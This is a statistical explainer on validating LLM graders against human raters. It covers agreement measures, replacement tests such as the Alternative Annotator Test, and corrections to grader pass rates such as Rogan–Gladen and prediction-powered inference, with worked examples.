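| Blank, a refusal, too short, mostly in Spanish, or mostly repeated or copied text | Automatic zero | 5% |
| Random sample | Person | 10% |
| Unfamiliar vocabulary or an unusual engine score | Expert marker | 2% |
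| Low confidence in the engine's score | Person | 16% |
| All others | Engine | 67% |

The markers don't see the engine's score, and their score becomes the final one. The random sample lets the agency check the engine on every kind of answer except the automatic zeros, which made up about 10% of essays and nearly 16% of those in grade 3. The agreement figures also leave out the automatic zeros, so they don't show how often a person would have given one of these answers a point.

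A separate statistical model produces the confidence value by predicting whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Its developers fitted it to answers that already had both scores, using patterns in the engine's output as predictors. Answers in the lowest tenth for confidence go to a person. The share sent to a person was actually 16%, because the company running the engine rebuilt it with answers from the 2024 tests and rescored everything, and an answer was sent if its confidence was low under either version.

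A developer could do something similar with an LLM judge by running it ten times on each answer and using the split in its verdicts, rather than its stated confidence, to predict whether it will match the panel. People would then grade the answers most likely to produce a mismatch.

### How well the Texas engine agreed with people

For short answers, Texas required the engine's exact agreement with human scorers to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two human scorers. It also applied the limits on loss of weighted kappa and on mean difference. For essays, it applied the minimum weighted kappa of 0.70 and the limit on mean difference. The table shows averages across tasks for answers that were not used to build the engine. Essays received separate scores for ideas and for conventions, such as spelling and grammar.

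| | Two people: exact agreement | Engine and people: exact agreement | Two people: weighted kappa | Engine and people: weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-point answers | 94% | 96% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Two-point answers | 76% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Essay conventions (0–4) | – | 59% | – | 0.85 |
| Essay ideas (0–6) | – | 53% | – | 0.90 |

There are no figures for two people on essays because the final essay score is itself normally the sum of two people's marks.

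The engine seems to agree with people on short answers more than people agree with each other, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The answers available for building and testing it were mostly ones on which two people had agreed, whereas the figures for two people come from a wider random sample. On the full random sample, agreement was 87.1% for the engine and 84.8% for two people. However, the engine's developers had already used, on average, 29% of the short answers in that sample to build and test it.

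Whether one two-point task in grade 10 passed depended on the sample. Two human raters agreed on 84.1% of answers. The engine agreed with human raters on 77.0% of the answers held out for testing, a shortfall of 7.1 points, which is over the limit. In the full random sample it agreed on 79.5%, a shortfall of 4.6 points, and the task passed. The agency's conclusion that every task met all the criteria refers to the full random sample.

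The essay figures show that weighted kappa can be high even when many scores are wrong. For ideas in the grade 4 essay, the engine had a weighted kappa of 0.88, but it matched the human score only 48% of the time and was off by two or more points on 10.6% of essays. Scores vary widely across the 0 to 6 scale, so a one-point error barely lowers kappa, even though it may matter to a pupil near a pass mark.

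Low confidence did identify answers that the engine scored poorly. On short answers, its average agreement with people fell from 87.1% in the random sample to 72.5% among low-confidence answers. Agreement between two people fell less, from 84.8% to 78.9%. By a rough calculation, if people scored the low-confidence short answers, the engine would agree with people on about 90% of the rest, compared with 87% if it scored everything. This gain would require a lot of human marking, and the engine would have given most of those answers the same score as people did.

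Weighted kappa exaggerates the engine's difficulty with low-confidence answers because their scores vary less. For the conventions score on the grade 4 essay, kappa fell from 0.82 in the random sample to 0.45 among low-confidence essays. The narrower spread of scores would have lowered it to about 0.62 even if the engine's errors had stayed the same size, so larger errors account for only about half of the drop.

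### Results for different groups of pupils

The agency repeated its checks for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White pupils, pupils from poorer families, and emergent bilingual pupils, who are still learning English. The engine met the criteria for every group on all the essays and one-point answers. It failed only on the same grade 10 task, where the shortfall in exact agreement was 5.5 points for boys and 5.8 for emergent bilingual pupils. The shortfall for all pupils was 4.6 points, so this looks more like a general weakness on the task than a problem specific to those groups.

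Meeting the limit in every group doesn't guarantee equal treatment. An engine could score one group 0.14 standard deviations too high and another 0.14 too low, and both would be within the limit despite a gap of 0.28. The gaps between groups in Texas were much smaller. For conventions in the grade 9 essay, for example, the engine scored White pupils 0.13 standard deviations lower than human raters did, and emergent bilingual pupils 0.04 lower.

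Exact agreement is a poor way to compare the groups. When scoring ideas in the same essay task, the engine gave the same score as human raters on 66% of emergent bilingual pupils' essays and 54% of White pupils' essays, yet weighted kappa was almost identical, at 0.92 and 0.91. This may be because more of the emergent bilingual pupils' essays scored zero, which may be easier to agree on. A developer comparing an LLM judge's agreement rates across languages or user groups should check for the same effect by looking at how the panel's ratings are distributed in each.

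## Testing whether a grader can replace a human rater

The natural way to test whether a grader can replace a human rater is to compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, though it is easy to do this unfairly. A fixed threshold, such as a kappa of 0.70, doesn't show whether the grader is worse than the person it would replace, because experienced raters might reach only 0.50 with each other on a hard task.

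### Comparing like with like

The three raters in the running example were unanimous on 134 answers and split two to one on 66. Any two raters agree on a unanimous answer, and one pair in three agrees on a split one, so two raters agreed 78% of the time on average. The grader matched the majority on 84% of the answers. It looks better than a human rater when that figure is compared with the 78%, but worse when compared with the raters' own average match with the majority, which was 89%.

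Both comparisons are unfair. The first favours the grader, because a majority vote usually contains fewer mistakes than one person's ratings and so is easier to agree with. The second favours the raters, because each rater's own vote helped to form the majority. A fair comparison uses the grader's agreement with individual raters, which averaged 80%, slightly more than the 78% agreement between two raters.

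A grader can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. Suppose each answer has a correct pass/fail label and two raters each choose it 80% of the time, with independent errors. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A grader that is always right agrees with each rater 80% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies if there is no correct label and four people in five prefer one answer. A grader that always picks the popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time. A grader that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other is therefore less idiosyncratic than a typical rater, but it may not be more accurate.

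### Leaving out one rater at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the fair comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test leaves out one rater and checks whether that rater or the grader is closer to the remaining raters. Closeness is measured by the share of remaining raters who gave the same label or, for numerical scores, by the typical distance from their scores.

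In the running example, suppose each rater was the odd one out on 22 of the 66 split answers. The table shows the result for one rater.

| Answers | Number | Closer to the other two raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three raters agree, and so does the grader | 122 | Tie |
| All three raters agree, but the grader differs | 12 | Left-out rater |
| Left-out rater is the odd one out, and the grader sides with the other two | 15 | Grader |
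| Left-out rater is the odd one out, and the grader sides with this rater | 7 | Tie |
| The other two raters disagree with each other | 44 | Tie |

A tie counts in favour of both the grader and the rater. The grader was at least as close as the rater on 188 answers, or 94%, and the rater was at least as close as the grader on 185, or 92.5%. Calderon and colleagues call these proportions advantage probabilities. Both are high mainly because 173 of the 200 answers are ties, which leaves only 27 where one was closer than the other.

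A grader is much cheaper than a person, so a developer might accept one that is slightly worse. The test therefore subtracts a margin, ε, from the rater's advantage probability before comparing it with the grader's. Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, reasoning that a more expensive rater justifies a larger margin.

To calculate the test statistic, give each answer a value *d* of 1 if the rater was closer, −1 if the grader was closer and 0 for a tie. Then

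t = (mean of *d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of answers. The mean here is (12 − 15) / 200 = −0.015 and *s* is 0.37. With a margin of 0.15, t is −6.3, so the grader clearly passes against this rater. With no margin, t is −0.6, which is far from significant.

The developer repeats this test for each rater and adjusts the significance level, because the tests share data and running several makes it more likely that the grader passes one by chance. The winning rate is the share of raters against whom the grader passes. If it is at least half, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to use the grader in place of human raters. The grader in the running example passes against all three raters.

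With six LLMs from 2024 and several ways of prompting them, nine of ten data sets had at least one combination that passed. Success also varied within a data set of skin lesion images, where the models that could read images passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The best models usually needed fewer than 100 items to pass with a margin of 0.2, and typically 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

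### Three raters and fifty items

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the test to validate two LLM judges in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They produce descriptions of what makes individual neurons in a language model activate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron had responded to a text, and Gemini 3 Flash picked the better of two descriptions. For each task, three graduate students rated 50 items, and the margin was 0.15.

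| | Judge's advantage probability | Raters' advantage probability | Winning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing among five descriptions | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 of 3 |
| Choosing between two descriptions | 0.90 | 0.89 | 3 of 3 |

Both judges passed, and Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that they can reliably substitute for human raters on these tasks.

That conclusion depends on few observations. In the second task, the average student was closer to the others on about five of the 50 items, the judge was closer on about six, and the rest were ties. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that neither judge's lead would be significant without the margin. The results do support the claim that each judge was not much worse than most of these three students, which may be enough for comparing neuron descriptions.

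### What a pass leaves open

A margin of 0.15 allows many errors. Suppose the grader in the running example had contradicted the panel on 30 of the 134 unanimous answers (22%), which are the clearest ones, instead of 12. It would still pass against all three raters, even though its agreement with the majority would fall from 84% to 75%.

Setting the margin by the cost of the rater also makes the test most lenient towards graders that replace experts. Developers often hire experts because mistakes can do serious harm, as with medical advice, and a smaller margin would make more sense there. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high, but with a margin of 0.2, a grader can make many errors and still reach a winning rate of 100%.

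With only three raters, the winning rate can take just four values, and the grader passes if it does well enough against two of them. If one rater is careless and the grader wins that comparison, it needs only one more win. Rating more answers makes each comparison more precise, but it doesn't show how the grader would compare with a fourth rater.

The test also uses the other raters' opinions as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge of labels always predicts the majority vote. If the grader and one of three raters notice a subtle error that the other two miss, the grader only ties with that rater when that rater is left out. If only the grader notices the error, it scores worse than each of the three raters.

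A later version of the test, by a team that includes the three researchers who developed the original, needs less information about the raters. The original compares the grader with particular people, so it requires a record of who gave each rating and enough ratings from each person. Many data sets lack these, especially when hundreds of crowd workers each rate a few items. The later version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), instead replaces one randomly chosen rating per item with the LLM's and measures whether agreement within the panel falls.

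The procedure draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and usually three human ratings for each. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha twice, once with only the human ratings and once with the LLM's rating in place of a human one. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference could vary by chance. The LLM passes if disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

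In the running example, alpha for the three people is about 0.54 if they passed 60% of the answers overall. Disagreement is then 0.46, so the swap could lower alpha by up to 0.046 and the grader would still pass the test. The swap raises alpha slightly, to about 0.56. The margin shrinks as human agreement rises, so the test is stricter on tasks where people nearly always agree.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Using the best of five prompting methods for each LLM raised the pass rate to 47%, but trying several prompts on the same items also gives an LLM more chances to pass by luck. In simulations where the researchers knew which annotator was more accurate, the new test made more correct decisions than the original.

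Omar and colleagues advise against using the test if human alpha is below 0.2, because the raters then have little shared judgement to preserve. They also warn that an LLM can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, because the test draws ratings from the whole pool. If every group's view matters, the developer can run the test separately for each group.

Both versions test whether a grader can replace one member of a panel, but developers usually replace the whole panel. In the earlier example, each rater was right 80% of the time, and a majority of three was right 90% of the time. Replacing that panel with a grader as good as one of its members would double the errors. Running the grader three times wouldn't help much, because it would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

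### How many people a grader is worth

The size of the human panel that a grader matches is more informative than whether the grader passes. In the example above, a grader that is right 90% of the time matches a panel of three raters.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* estimated this size for LLMs that look for faulty sentence pairs in grammar tests. A pair is faulty if its official label lacks majority support among native speakers. The English data contain 348 pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and the Quebec French data contain 1,693 pairs, each judged by 12.

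The researchers shuffled the judges 1,000 times. Each time, the first one, three and five judges formed panels, and the remaining judges decided which labels were wrong. The researchers scored both the panels and the LLMs against these decisions, which neither had helped to make. They used F1, which penalises both failing to flag wrong labels and flagging correct ones.

| | English: F1 | French: F1 |
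| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Three judges | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Five judges | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Best LLM method | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The best method in English was Gemini 3.8 Flash rating each sentence separately. In French it was the majority vote of three LLMs that each picked the better of two sentences. Both scored above one human judge and below three. The researchers conclude that no LLM method is worth more than one judge, but they didn't test panels of two, so the best methods could be worth anywhere from one judge to nearly three.

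The English estimate is very uncertain because judges rejected only 19 of the 348 labels. The best LLM method's F1 was 0.077 below that of three judges, with a 95% interval from 0.304 below to 0.150 above, so the method could be much worse than three judges or better. Before seeing any results, the researchers had decided that full confirmation of their hypothesis required an interval that excluded zero, so they report only a "weak pass". The French data give firmer evidence because they contain 112 rejected labels. In those data, five of the seven LLM methods scored below five judges by more than chance would explain. However, the researchers left the French data out of the formal test because judges agreed less consistently about which labels were wrong.

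When LLMs picked the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the majority of the remaining human judges on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 87% for one human judge and 93% for five. The LLMs would probably have passed the Alternative Annotator Test easily, but they found only 9% to 20% of the wrong labels, while one human judge found 47%. Because nearly all the labels were right, an LLM could agree with people almost all the time by rarely questioning a label.

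The LLMs' mistakes also favoured the models being tested. The researchers scored ten smaller language models on the pairs whose labels people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs flagged by Gemini's ratings than on the rest, so deleting the flagged pairs would remove many valid but difficult items. Deleting them raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting random pairs did, but hardly changed the models' ranking. A repeat on Dutch data found the same pattern, with a smaller accuracy gap of 13.4 points.

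These results come from one unusual task with few positive cases, so they don't show that LLMs in general are worth at most one human judge. They do show that the equivalent panel size depends on the measure. Measured by agreement alone, the same English methods would have been worth at least five judges.

### Whether a grader looks like a typical rater

*Judge's Verdict* treats the question as a kind of Turing test, in which the grader should be hard to tell apart from the human raters. Three people and 54 LLMs scored 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers calculated each LLM's average kappa with the three people and compared it with the kappas between the people themselves:

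z = (LLM's average kappa − human average) / standard deviation of the human kappas

An LLM counted as "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the LLMs that had passed an earlier correlation test, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three kappas. The published scores imply that it was about 0.02, so small differences in kappa decided an LLM's category. Qwen3-30B was classified as human-like with a kappa of 0.780, and Mixtral 8x22B as super-consistent with 0.813. If the three human kappas had happened to be closer together, the human-like range would have been narrower and some of the human-like LLMs would have fallen outside it.

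Being typical is also a strange goal for a grader. An LLM that combined the strengths of all three people would agree with each of them unusually well, and the test would classify it as less human-like. The researchers acknowledge that a super-consistent score could reflect greater reliability or oversimplified judgments. A developer who wants accurate ratings needs to know whether the grader is worse than a person, so a test that penalises only lower agreement is more useful.

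### Expert marks and non-expert graders

The human raters a grader would replace are often not experts. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured how far the marks given by LLM graders and by non-experts were from expert marks. They compared them on 235 school essays, 48 long biology answers, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software, and 596 responses to harmful requests.

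They compared five ways of building a grader:

- The simplest gives the LLM the experts' rubric in a single prompt.
- Metaprompting has an LLM rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method checks each required item in a separate call and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition splits a general rubric into weighted parts.
- Prompt optimisation searches automatically for wording that reduces errors on synthetic examples.

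The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert marks, adjusted to make the different scales comparable. The "split rubric" column uses the list-of-items method for biology and DNA ordering, and criteria decomposition for the other two tasks.

| | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split rubric | Optimised prompt | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.159 |
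| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.187 |
| DNA ordering | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 | – |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 | – |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task, while the elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. Dev and colleagues suggest that extra detail can add noise to the grading and that optimisation probably overfitted to the synthetic examples. Smaller models sometimes did better with a separate check for each item, which cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155. All five models in the study are now old, so the ranking of methods may differ for current models.

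The comparison with non-experts is much weaker evidence, as Dev and colleagues emphasise. Three administrative assistants marked the essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology marked the biology answers. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was three percentage points lower than the non-experts', a significant difference. On biology, it was 5.3 points lower in a simple comparison. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

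The adjusted biology comparison uses a human error of about 14%, although the three graders averaged 18.7%. It therefore seems to compare GPT-4.1 with one of the better graders instead of the average. With three graders, the result can depend on which one represents "a non-expert".

Dev and colleagues estimate that the LLM grader took less than a thousandth of the time and money that the non-experts did. They recommend checking such graders against experts, then using the graders to replace or assist non-experts in large evaluations. Their results don't show whether the grader could replace an expert. Testing that would require leaving out one expert at a time and measuring how far that expert's ratings were from the others'.

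### Replacing raters or supplementing them

Supporters of replacement argue that human raters get tired and misread instructions, and that a developer who insists on human ratings may end up with a small evaluation or none. If a grader is about as good as the available raters, the money saved on raters could pay for testing many more answers. Calderon and colleagues accordingly say that once an LLM has passed their test, researchers can rely on its labels for the rest of their work.

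Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the usual practice of collecting human ratings, showing that the grader agrees with them and then discarding the ratings, partly because agreement can vary greatly within one evaluation. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. A grader with acceptable average agreement could therefore be almost useless on some aspects.

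Kim proposes having the LLM rate every item and people rate a random subset, then combining both sets of ratings into one estimate. The human ratings remain the standard, and the LLM's ratings only make the estimate more precise. If the LLM rates poorly, the estimate is less precise but still not biased towards the LLM's ratings.

The number of human ratings this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the LLM's ratings predict. Suppose a developer wants an average as precise as 200 human ratings would give. If R² is 0.70 and the LLM rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. More LLM ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. If R² is zero, the developer still needs all 200.

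In the running example, the correlation between the grader and the panel's majority was 0.66, so R² was 0.44. With 2,000 grader verdicts, the panel would still have to rate about 118 answers to match the precision of 200 panel ratings alone. The Alternative Annotator Test would let the developer stop using the panel, while Kim's method would reduce the panel's work by only about 40%.

This difference arises because the two methods protect against different problems. The Alternative Annotator Test checks whether the grader agrees with human raters about as closely as another person would. A grader can pass and still have a small, consistent bias that shifts a system's average score. A random sample of human ratings lets researchers measure and remove that bias.

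The case for supplementing is therefore stronger for reporting a system's pass rate or comparing two similar systems. Kim accepts that replacement may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarks, and it is also reasonable when the differences between systems are much larger than any plausible bias. The human sample has to come from the answers under evaluation, because ratings of an older chatbot can't show whether the grader is biased towards the current one.

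Supplementing the grader with a sample of human ratings is less helpful for screening, because the sample can correct the estimated share of bad answers but can't identify which of the unsampled answers the grader got wrong. A developer who has to decide on every answer must either trust the grader's individual verdicts or have people check some of them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* recommends having people check the items that an LLM flags instead of deleting them automatically. That would keep valid items that were flagged by mistake, but people would also need to check some of the unflagged items, because the LLMs in that study missed most of the wrong English labels when they chose between two sentences.

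## Correcting grader scores with a small set of human ratings

A grader that makes too many mistakes to replace a human panel can still help measure a system's quality. If people rate a few hundred answers that the grader has also scored (the calibration set), the developer can estimate the grader's errors and adjust its pass rate.

In the running example, the 200 answers with panel ratings can serve as the calibration set. Suppose the grader then scores 2,000 new answers from each of two other systems, X and Y, and passes 70% of X's answers and 50% of Y's.

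### Why the raw pass rate is biased

The grader passes 90% of good answers and 25% of bad ones. If θ is a system's true pass rate, meaning the share of its answers that the panel would pass, the grader's pass rate will be about

p = 0.90θ + 0.25(1 − θ) = 0.25 + 0.65θ

A system with no good answers would still get 25%, and a perfect system would get only 90%. The grader's rate is too high when the true rate is below about 71% and too low when it is above that. The measured gap between any two systems is 65% of the true gap.

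Scoring more answers doesn't remove this bias. With 2,000 answers, the usual 95% interval for system X runs from 68% to 72%, but it accounts only for chance in which answers the grader scored. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 that scored 1,000 answers at a time. The usual interval almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few true rates where the bias happened to be small.

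### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the same relationship between the observed and true rates:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity. Solving for θ gives

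θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| | Grader's pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System X | 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69 |
| System Y | 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. A small J makes the correction unstable. If J is 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the grader's pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

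The formula can also give impossible results, such as a corrected rate of −5% if the grader passed 22% of a system's answers. A slightly negative value may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one suggests that the grader's error rates on the calibration set don't apply to the new system. Lee and colleagues cut intervals off at 0 and 1.

### Including the uncertainty about the grader

The developer has only estimated the grader's sensitivity and specificity, from 120 good answers and 80 bad ones. A confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use the approximate variance

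[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of answers that only the grader scored, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set. For system X, this gives a standard error of 0.040 and a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.77. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs slightly so that the interval works better with small samples, which here moves the upper end to 0.78.)

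The margin of error is about 8 points either way for the corrected rate, compared with 2 points for the raw rate. About 85% of the variance comes from the calibration set, so scoring a million answers with the grader would only reduce the margin to about 7 points. Rating more answers by hand would reduce it much more.

The gap between X and Y has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.38. This interval is narrower than the separate intervals for the two systems would suggest, because a mistake in the grader's estimated error rates shifts both corrected rates in the same direction. The interval is valid only if the grader has the same error rates on both systems.

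Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest to calculate the true win rates of six models. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

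A better mix of good and bad answers in the calibration set can narrow the interval. If the grader's error rates are low, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of bad to good answers of about

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

For system X, this means 81 bad answers and 119 good ones, almost exactly what the developer already has. For system Y, it means 122 bad and 78 good, which would reduce the margin from 10 points to 9. Lee and colleagues suggest first estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind.

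Nobody knows whether an answer is good or bad until the panel has rated it, so if 40% of answers are bad, the panel would have to rate about 305 to find 122 bad ones. The panel could rate fewer answers if they came from a weaker system, but the grader may recognise that system's bad answers more easily. The developer also can't find bad answers by selecting those that the grader failed, because that would make the grader's specificity look too high.

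### Subtracting the grader's average error

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. The developer calculates the grader's average error on the rated answers and subtracts it from the grader's pass rate:

estimate = grader's rate on all outputs − (grader's rate on rated outputs − panel's rate on rated outputs)

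In the running example, the grader passed 64% of the rated answers and the panel passed 60%, so the average error is 0.04. Subtracting this error lowers system X's pass rate from 0.70 to 0.66 and system Y's from 0.50 to 0.46. The gap between them stays at 0.20, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction increased it to 0.31.

The two methods disagree because they are valid under different conditions. Subtracting the average error works if the panel rated a random sample of the outputs whose pass rate the developer wants to know. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't require such a sample, but it assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set and the new outputs.

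If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the average error changes with the true pass rate, θ. This grader's average error is 0.25 − 0.35θ, which is 0.04 when the panel would pass 60% of answers, but 0.01 for a system at 69% and 0.12 for one at 38%. Subtracting 0.04 from system Y's rate would therefore leave it almost 8 points too high. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations that held the judge's error rates constant. When the calibration set and the new outputs had different true pass rates, prediction-powered inference gave biased estimates, but the Rogan–Gladen correction didn't.

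A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's scores a weight, λ. It turns out that all of these estimates have the same form:

estimate = panel's rate on rated outputs + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on rated outputs)

For system X, that is 0.60 + λ × (0.70 − 0.64).

| Method | λ | Estimate for system X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel ratings alone | 0 | 0.60 |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | 0.64 |
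| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.66 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.54 | 0.69 |

The right λ depends on why the grader passed more of the new answers (70%) than of the rated ones (64%). If the rated answers are a random sample of X's output, they included too few grader passes by chance. The panel passed 84% of the answers that the grader passed and 17% of those it failed, a difference of 68 points before rounding. A six-point shortfall in grader passes would therefore lower the panel's pass rate by about four points. PPI++ sets λ slightly below 0.68 because the 2,000 new answers are also a sample.

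If the rated answers came from a different system, the difference may be real. The grader shrinks real differences to 65% of their size, so a six-point rise in its pass rate implies the new system is about nine points better.

The size of the difference helps show which explanation is plausible. A difference of six points between a random sample of 200 and the other 2,000 would occur by chance about 9% of the time, while a difference of 14 points, as with system Y, would almost never occur by chance. But a small difference can't prove that the sample was random, so the developer has to know how the rated answers were chosen.

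### Which correction is more precise

Suppose the 200 rated answers are a random sample of one system's output, and the grader passes 64% of that system's other 2,000 answers. Every method then gives an estimate of 0.60, but with a different margin of error. The last column shows how many panel ratings would give the same margin without using the grader.

| Method | 95% margin | Equivalent panel ratings |
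| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel ratings alone | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.3 points | 133 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points | 265 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 points | 333 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the grader, because it uses the 200 ratings only to estimate the grader's error rates. It discards the most direct evidence about the system, which is that the panel passed 60% of the system's answers.

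In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also derive an estimator with the smallest variance possible under their assumptions. It replaces each of the grader's verdicts with the panel's pass rate for answers that received that verdict (84% for a pass and 17% for a fail in the running example) and uses the rated answers to correct any remaining error. In their simulations, this estimator did better than plain prediction-powered inference, which did better than Rogan–Gladen. For pass/fail labels, it is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples, so developers who already use PPI++ gain nothing by switching. For scores on a scale, it can be more precise than PPI++, because the panel's average score may not rise in a straight line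 with the grader's.

Chen and colleagues assume that the panel rated a random sample of the outputs, so their result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that Rogan–Gladen is safer when the pass rate differs between the calibration set and the new outputs. A developer who can have people rate a random sample from each system should use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is useful when that is impossible, for example when the only human ratings are of last year's system.

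Lee and colleagues also calculated when the Rogan–Gladen correction is better than estimating the pass rate from the same number of human ratings alone. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be better, even with unlimited grader scores. If both are 90%, the correction is better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Chatbot Arena may make the judges look worse than they are, since each comparison has only one user's vote.

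### Choosing how many outputs people should rate

In Kim's two-stage design, people rate a sample of the items that the LLM has rated, and the developer sets each item's chance of selection. The estimate is the sum of the predicted human ratings for all items, plus a correction for each item that people rated. The correction is the prediction error divided by that item's chance of selection.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. Here the developer knows the selection probabilities, so even a poor LLM judge doesn't bias the result in large samples. This no longer holds if the developer picks the most interesting-looking answers for human rating, because the selection probabilities are then unknown.

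The known probabilities also let the developer rate some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose the grader passes 1,280 of 2,000 answers and fails 720. The developer wants to study the failures, so the panel rates one in five of them (144) and only one in 20 of the passes (64). It overturns 24 of the fails and 10 of the passes. Each overturned fail stands for five answers and each overturned pass for 20, so the estimated pass rate is

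(1,280 + 24 × 5 − 10 × 20) / 2,000 = 0.60

Without the weights, the panel would seem to have found 14 more good answers than the grader did among the 208 rated, so the developer would raise the pass rate from 0.64 to 0.71.

The sample-size rule follows from the estimator's variance. Suppose the developer wants the precision of n* human ratings, the LLM rates N items, and R² again measures how well its ratings predict human ones. With equal selection probabilities, the number of items that people need to rate is

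n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In the earlier example, R² was 0.70, the target was 200 and the LLM rated 2,000 items, so this rule gave 65 human ratings. If people can rate 100 items, the LLM needs to rate only 350. More LLM ratings help very little when R² is low. For a target of 100, doubling the LLM ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if it is 0.8.

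Developers usually estimate R² from a small pilot, and if the estimate is too high, they collect too few human ratings. If a developer planned for an R² of 0.70 and collected 65 ratings, but R² was really 0.44 as in the running example, the result would have the precision of about 113 human ratings instead of 200. The corrected estimate would still be unbiased, and an interval calculated from the actual data would be correspondingly wider. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low R².

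People should rate more items of the kinds whose ratings the LLM predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, there are 500 items of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. To match 200 human ratings, people need to rate at least 94 items, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. Kim contrasts this with a design that needs 195, but that design has people rate far more of the items that the LLM predicts well. Rating the same share of both kinds would take about 101, only about seven more than the minimum. Across the cases that Kim examined, the saving over equal shares was at most 12.9%. A developer who doesn't know R² for each kind of item therefore loses little by having people rate the same share of each.

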